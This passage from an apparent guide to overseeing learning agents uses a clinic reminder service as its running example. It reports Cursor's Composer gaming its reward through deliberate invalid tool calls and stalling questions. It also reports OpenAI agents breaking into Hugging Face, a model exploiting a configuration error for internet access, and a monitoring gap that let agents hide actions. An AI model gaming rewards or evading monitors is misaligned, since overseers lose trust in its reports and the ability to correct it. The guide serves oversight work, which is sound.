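2. It adjusts the model's weights to increase these rewards.
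3. It runs a set of tests, including one called CursorBench, to check that the new version isn't significantly worse than the old one.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data come from the version being trained, but people have little time to review each version. In the time between a Monday and a Thursday review of the reminder service, Cursor could release 14 versions.

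In one case, Composer learned to avoid penalties by making mistakes on purpose. It often has to call a tool, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded examples in which the call was invalid. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those examples were discarded instead of penalized. If success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 30%, a real attempt has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

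The other case was harder to recognise because a good assistant does ask clarifying questions when a request is unclear. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Nothing in the reward made it stop asking, and its rate of editing would have fallen sharply if nobody had stepped in. Jackson and colleagues say that monitoring caught the problem and that they then changed the reward. Their chart tracks the percentage of edits, an example of monitoring the mix of actions as well as the reward.

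Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a greater risk when an agent learns from real use, but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work doesn't get done. Users' noticing helps only if their dissatisfaction affects the reward. In the first case, Cursor discarded the failures, and in the second, it recorded no penalty for the missing edits. Cursor found both of these problems, so they don't show how many others it missed.

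Before releasing an improved Composer 1.5, Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users. Agent edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor didn't publish sample sizes or margins of error, or say how long an edit had to stay to count. Faster responses could account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

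All of these figures come from the company. In 2026, Behdin and colleagues cited the Tab results, along with Lyft's, as evidence for continual learning. They took the numbers from the companies' publications, so their paper is not an independent check.

The reminder service could make the same mistake Cursor made with the broken calls. Suppose half of its recipients reply 80% of the time and the other half 20%, and the service leaves undelivered messages out of the reply rate. The agent might learn to send the second group a version with a long link that their spam filters block. The recorded rate would rise from 50% to 80%, while replies would fall from 500 to 400 a day. The service should therefore count every undelivered message as one without a reply, just as it keeps counting people who have left. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a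 missing response isn't a neutral result, because it can mean that someone has lost interest.

### Outcomes and horizons for the review

Reviewers need at least one outcome that the agent doesn't learn from. For the reminder service, this could be whether people keep their appointments. If replies rise and attendance doesn't, the agent may have found a way to get replies without helping the clinic. Once a month, staff could check attendance for the 350 people in the control group and 350 others chosen at random. That is enough people to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, but not one of 3.

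If the owner later adds attendance to the reward, reviewers will need a different outcome for the check. HeartSteps has already changed its target once. In *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that the second version tried to increase steps in the half hour after a suggestion. The third will instead target how people feel about physical activity, because recent research suggests that these feelings predict lasting activity better than short bouts of exercise do. That may be a better target, but an agent could still learn to improve people's answers without making them more active.

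The review also has to cover a longer period than the reward, because the agent receives its reward after a day, while the urgent message takes three weeks to fall below the standard one. Once a month, reviewers should compare the fixed groups on total replies per person since the test began, counting people who have cancelled as zero.

A message should replace the standard one only after the test group has received it for four weeks. The first planned test after that is on day 30. If a message really gets a 60% reply rate, waiting from day 20 to day 30 loses about 900 replies. Adopting the urgent message on day 20 would lose more replies than that in its fourth week alone.

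## Conducting the review and acting on it

Every Monday and Thursday, two people have an hour to decide what the agent may do until the next review. They need the same figures in the same order each time, so they notice when one is missing. Gazi and colleagues point out that people can analyse the data up to a set date while the agent keeps running, and apply their conclusions later.

### What reviewers need to see

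Suppose it is day 20 of the short message's test, the second planned test is due, and the message has received 168 replies to 400 reminders. The review file could look like this.

| Item | Entry on day 20 |
|---|---|
| Budget spent | 400 short messages of 400 allowed, never more than 20 in a day |
| Loss so far | About 32 replies, plausibly between 2 and 62, with 200 tolerated |
| Alarms since the last review | One, on cancellations; a duplicated data file caused it, and staff cleared it in three hours |
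| Sampled cases | 30 recipients, with the message, any written answer and any complaint |
| Policy versions | Which version ran on which days, what changed and who approved it |
| Action probabilities | 2% for the short message, from one random draw of the test group |
| Missing data | Undelivered messages, late outcomes and people who have left |

The range for the loss comes from the confidence sequence calculated earlier. Without it, reviewers might treat 32 lost replies as an exact figure.

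Policy versions and probabilities are the hardest items to recover later. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that an operating-system update can force a code change mid-trial, after which the old probabilities may be impossible to recalculate. Their system therefore saved each situation, action, reward and probability, along with the random seeds and every version of the code.

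Reviewers can see things in sampled cases that no metric measures. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix checks a language model that approves or rejects short explanations of its recommendations. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations. The sample has fixed shares of explanations that the model passed at once, passed after revision or rejected, and is weighted towards new titles, where changes are likely to appear first.

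An alert goes out if the model agrees with the majority much less often than the average rater does. No alert went out during a five-week test, but the raters repeatedly found problems that the agreement figures didn't show, such as comparisons of two stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural backgrounds.

If a fault affects one recipient in 100, a sample of 30 has a 26% chance of including at least one affected person, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. At 30 cases per review, the reminder service's reviewers will have checked 300 cases after five weeks. The sample should include undelivered and blocked messages as well as delivered ones.

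### Five possible decisions

| Decision | When it fits | What the reminder service does |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | No boundary crossed and no unexplained alarm | Allows 20 short messages a day until the next review |
| Reduce | A doubtful sign, or too few staff to follow up | Lowers the cap, for example to 10 a day |
| Collect more data | The records can't answer the question | Phones a random sample of recipients, or reads more cases |
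| Roll back | A new version does worse than the one before | Restores the previous version and lets learning continue |
| Stop | A message crosses the harm boundary, or someone reports an injury | Takes the message off the approved list and sends the standard one |

On day 20 the reviewers stop the test because the message's results have crossed Pocock's boundary for harm. Reviewers may also stop a test before it reaches a boundary, as a clinical trial's data monitoring committee can. If they decide to collect more data, the test must not exceed the planned 1,000 reminders.

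Each renewal should have an end date. If nobody makes a decision by then, the exploration budget should lapse.

Suppose both reviewers are ill on a Thursday. If permission continues automatically and the message being tested gets no replies, the service loses 10 replies a day until they return. If permission lapses and the message would have had a reply rate of 55%, the service forgoes one reply a day. A missed review may also mean that people are overloaded or that alarms are going to the wrong address, and the agent should not be experimenting in either case. The lapse also gives developers who want the experiment to continue a reason to make sure the review takes place, whereas automatic renewal would let them benefit from a missed review.

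A message that everyone already receives, however, should stay in place after the lapse. Replacing a message with a 60% reply rate with the standard one would lose 100 replies a day, and the alarms still monitor the adopted message. The lapse should end exploration and policy changes. The check between the agent and the sending system can enforce this if it stores an end date with the cap and treats the cap as zero after that date.

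### The Oralytics dental trial

A small team monitored the agent in Oralytics, the tooth-brushing app, as it learned during a clinical trial. Participants were at risk of dental disease and received an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing. After a pilot with ten people in spring 2023, the main trial began that autumn. Trella and colleagues report that it had 70 participants, each taking part for 70 days, with about five people joining every two weeks.

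The agent decided whether to send a prompt twice a day, an hour before each person's usual brushing time. That makes 140 decisions per person, or 9,800 for 70 people. The agent used a form of Thompson sampling and kept its probability of sending a prompt away from 0 and 1, so that researchers could later compare prompts with no prompts. It updated its policy every Sunday, using the data collected so far from all participants.

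Whenever the agent chose an action, it also produced a schedule for the full 70 days, so that the phone would still have instructions if the connection failed. The schedule used current data for the first day and partly outdated data for the rest of the first two weeks. After that, each decision had a fixed 0.5 probability of a prompt. If any step in choosing actions failed, the whole schedule used this fixed probability. The system stored damaged or late data but did not learn from them.

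A probability of 0.5 suited Oralytics because sending a prompt and not sending one were both acceptable. In the reminder service, 500 people a day would get the short message at that probability, so the standard message remains the right fallback.

Every day, staff checked the number of prompts per participant and contacted the engineers if it was too high or too low. Automatic checks sorted problems into three levels.

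| Level | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Harms the participant's experience or the scientific value of the data | Far too many prompts, or a database that doesn't save | Immediate email and immediate attention |
| Yellow | Stops the agent from learning or personalising | Sensor data that don't arrive | Immediate email, but less urgent because of the fallback |
| Green | Affects the later analysis | A failed call between two systems | A written record for the analysts |

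By spring 2024, the learning algorithm had caused no red problems. Trella and colleagues describe two other faults in detail.

In one, the agent could not work out a participant's current situation because the app data were missing. An automatic check detected this and emailed the engineers. They found that the agent's software was exceeding the limit on requests per minute to the main controller, the program that collected data and scheduled the prompts. The limit had not mattered until more participants joined. The engineers fixed the fault by combining requests more efficiently.

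Staff found the other fault when they saw on their dashboard that only a small fraction of participants had prompts scheduled. The main controller did not wait long enough to receive everyone's schedule, so it sent some participants a blank one. The agent's software was working properly. The controller's team fixed the fault the next business day, and the agent's team recorded which people and decisions were affected.

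Both faults were in the exchange of data between the agent's software and the main controller, not in the learning algorithm. Five people joined every two weeks and each took part for ten weeks, so about 25 were taking part at once. The pilot had only ten people and may have been too small to reveal a capacity problem. A service should therefore test its systems at full load before release.

Trella and colleagues classed the blank schedules as green, even though some participants were left without prompts. That classification is understandable for engineers responsible only for the algorithm, but participants are affected the same way whichever program fails, so the reminder service should set the level by the effect on recipients. Reviewers also need the number of messages delivered, because the agent's own records would have looked normal during this fault.

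*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) reports that the trial had a final total of 79 participants and ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Another company ran the app and supplied the brushing data, so the agent's team had little control over either. The trial can compare occasions with and without a prompt, but because all participants got the app, it can't show how people would have brushed without Oralytics. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that a randomised controlled trial was to follow in spring 2025.

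### OpenAI's rule for pausing training

A response time of one day was acceptable when tooth-brushing prompts went missing. In August 2026, OpenAI set a much shorter response time for training its most capable models. A month earlier, agents it was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks.

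OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the procedure.

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators.
2. The investigators examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system first picks up the activity.
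4. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

An hour can therefore pass between the first sign and the pause, even if everyone meets the deadlines. The 30-minute alert time is a target, and the pause depends on people doing what the company expects. But by default, the activity stops if nobody can explain it, just as the reminder service's budget lapses if nobody renews it.

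The rule covers all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered every other use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute, which is the compute used to run models to produce output. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that the company won't pass this cost on to customers and didn't say what share of its computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total compute used for monitoring.

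OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, that run restarted on 28 August. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of agents tried to break out of the research environments and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found.

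The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a 30-minute deadline does not help with unmonitored actions. OpenAI says that it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

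Most of this concerns training runs inside a company, which differ from agents in public use in two ways. Pausing a released agent interrupts a service instead of just delaying research, so the agent needs a fallback. A training run also isn't supposed to affect outsiders, so a single connection to an outside computer is enough to justify an alert. The reminder agent is meant to contact 1,000 people a day, so a monitor has to check whether the results are worse than they should be.

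That judgement takes days, so a 30-minute deadline would be of little use for monitoring the reply rate. A short deadline makes more sense for checks that don't depend on outcomes, such as the cap and the list of approved texts, but there the service can block the message automatically without waiting for a review. For a statistical alarm, the owner could require staff to explain it by the end of the next working day, and suspend exploration until they do.

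### Retraining, alerting or rolling back

Once people confirm that outcomes are worse, they can update the policy with new data, keep it while they investigate, or return to an earlier one. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a method that chooses among these responses automatically. The method is for models whose predictions, such as whether a flight will be late, can be checked against the correct answers only later.

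1. The method retrains the model only if a detector has found a change, at least 70% of the answers in the training period have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount.
2. If the detector has found a change but one of the other conditions fails, the method alerts a person and keeps the current model.
3. A retrained model first handles 20% of cases until 300 of them have known answers, then all cases until another 600 do. Engineers call such a limited release a canary.
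4. The method rolls back if the new model does clearly worse than the old one, does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or receives damaged data. After damaged data, it blocks retraining until the data have been clean for a while or a time limit has passed.

To replace the old model permanently, the new model must also be the correct one often enough in cases where exactly one of the two was right.

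Sadeghian and colleagues compared this method with six simpler ones on 13 data streams, eight real and five with artificial changes. They scored each method by its number of correct predictions minus a penalty for every retraining, alert and rollback. The results did not support their prediction that their method would never do meaningfully worse than the others.

When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the penalty for one wrong prediction, the best average score on every stream came from retraining either at fixed intervals or at every detector signal. In a follow-up with that penalty, removing the canary improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. The canary had rejected many new models that would have been better than the old ones.

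The method did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, for a range of retraining costs, it beat retraining at fixed intervals, retraining at every signal and never responding.

| Data | Price of one retraining, in wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with damaged data followed by a real change | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with a gradual change | 162 to 1,984 |
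| Electricity, with an abrupt change | 237 to 961 |

Retraining freely worked better below these ranges, and doing nothing worked better above them. Four other streams had no such range, and repeated runs gave conflicting results on the remaining five. A rival method that retrained only when the expected gain exceeded the price outperformed the three-response method on 10 of 13 streams at prices up to 10.

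The rollbacks were a particular disappointment. The researchers had expected them to limit the harm from subtly damaged data, and built a stream to test this. The method rolled back about nine times per run but scored about 301,500, compared with 327,300 for retraining at every signal. It did avoid needless work elsewhere. On the electricity data with an abrupt change, it retrained twice per run before the change, compared with 17 times for the method that followed every signal. (Some of those 17 may have been justified, because the real data also drift.)

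For the reminder service, checking a policy update takes two people an hour each, and a lost reply means a five-minute phone call. One update therefore takes as much time as 24 lost replies, and 24 is below all four ranges. This suggests that simple updates at each review are enough. The comparison is rough because a lost reply isn't quite the same as a wrong prediction, and the score gives no special weight to rare serious harm.

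The method also can't keep up with changes that come faster than it can complete a full cycle. In the study, a cycle takes about 6,400 cases from the start of the change, with answers arriving 800 cases late. That is about a week at 1,000 reminders a day. If the cap of 20 a day applied to the new version, the first stage of the canary alone would take 15 days.

Comparing two versions of an agent takes more data than comparing two versions of a predictor. Both versions of a predictor can guess the outcome of the same flight, and researchers can then see which was right. When an agent sends messages, each recipient gets only one, so nobody learns how the same person would have answered the other version's message. The service has to compare randomly chosen groups instead. Tests before release, like those Cursor runs, can catch some faults but not a change in how people respond.

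Reviewers should base the choice on how the adopted message is performing now compared with the control group, not only with its own past results. Suppose the short message used to get a 60% reply rate and the standard one 50%.

| Short message now | Control group now | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | Roll back, which gains 200 replies a day |
| 55% | 50% | Keep the message and look for the cause |
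| 40% | 30% | Keep the message, and update the policy once enough new results are in |
| 0% | 0% | Stop learning and check the reply counter and the sending system |

The result in the second row would set off an alarm designed for a 5-point fall, but rolling back would lose another 50 replies a day. With 50 control messages a day, three days of results give the control group's rate only to within 8 points. Reviewers can therefore act on the first row at once, but they need weeks to confirm the second.

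### Reviewer hours

The workload estimates below for the reminder service are based on one minute to read a sampled case and half a minute to look up one person's attendance.

| Task | Number a month | Time for each | Staff hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned reviews | 8.7 | 2 people for 1 hour | 17.3 |
| False alarms | Up to 1.5 | 2 hours | Up to 3 |
| Sampled cases | 260 | 2 readers for 1 minute | 8.7 |
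| Attendance checks | 700 | 30 seconds | 5.8 |
| Total | | | About 35 |

Thirty-five hours is enough time for 420 five-minute phone calls, or 14 a day. A new message therefore has to raise the reply rate by 1.4 percentage points to save as much time as the reviews take. If the owner doesn't expect an improvement that large, keeping the standard message and not running a learning agent takes less time.

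Larger systems need far more time. Three people rate each of Netflix's 300 weekly explanations, and at one minute per rating, those 900 ratings would take 15 hours a week. A 30-minute deadline like OpenAI's requires each of the three teams to have someone reachable for all 168 hours of the week, which takes more than four people per team working 40-hour weeks.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

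These hours are wasted if reviewers approve everything. People are worse at finding things they rarely see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers search for tools in simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the scans contained one, but 30% when only one scan in 100 did.

A computer's wrong recommendation can mislead even experienced reviewers. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. In hospitals, doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, according to a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues. Many of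 those overrides may have been justified, but a doctor who dismisses nearly all alerts can easily dismiss an important one.

None of these studies involved people reviewing a learning agent, so the percentages may not apply here. But the reminder service has similar conditions. If a real fault occurs every 60 days and there are 1.5 false alarms a month, one alarm in four is real. With 100 monitors at the same threshold, there could be 30 false alarms a month, and only one alarm in 61 would be real. Reviewing those false alarms would also take up to 60 staff hours. Keeping the number of alarms low therefore helps reviewers stay attentive and saves them time.

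To measure how often reviewers miss faults, the owner can have someone add five invented cases with known faults to the 260 sampled each month, and tell the reviewers afterwards which they were. After a year, the 60 added cases give an estimate of the share missed that is accurate to within about 12 percentage points. If reviewers miss many, reviews should be closer together, according to Deeb and Hryniewicz's formula. The agent must not learn from the invented cases.

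Each reviewer should write down a decision and a reason before seeing any recommendation or the other reviewer's opinion. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults independently, together they miss 9%, but if the second just agrees with the first, they still miss 30%.

### Legal duties for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act has two rules specifically for systems that keep learning after release. Both apply only to uses that the law classes as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and many medical devices.

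Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. For example, an agent may stop writing to people who rarely reply and then have no data showing that they would. Developers must eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible and take suitable measures against any that remain.

Article 43 requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment before release and a new one after any substantial modification. But changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. The Act also requires automatic logs, monitoring after release, and oversight by people who can stop the system and know about the tendency to rely too much on its output.

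These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In the United States, Congress gave the FDA the power in December 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device and may later make the changes it describes without a new application. The FDA completed its guidance for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain three parts:

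- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make,
- a protocol for the data, retraining, tests and acceptance limits, and for how updates reach users, and
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

The changes may be automatic, but the device has to stay within its intended use. If an update fails the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan.

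A service that only reminds people of appointments probably falls outside both sets of rules, though one that advised patients on medicines could count as a medical device. The owner of a reminder service can still use the same division between planned and unplanned changes. Reviewers may raise the cap or adopt an approved text under the existing plan, because the plan sets the conditions for both. A new reward, a new group of recipients, or texts that a language model writes for each person would need a new plan and new approval.
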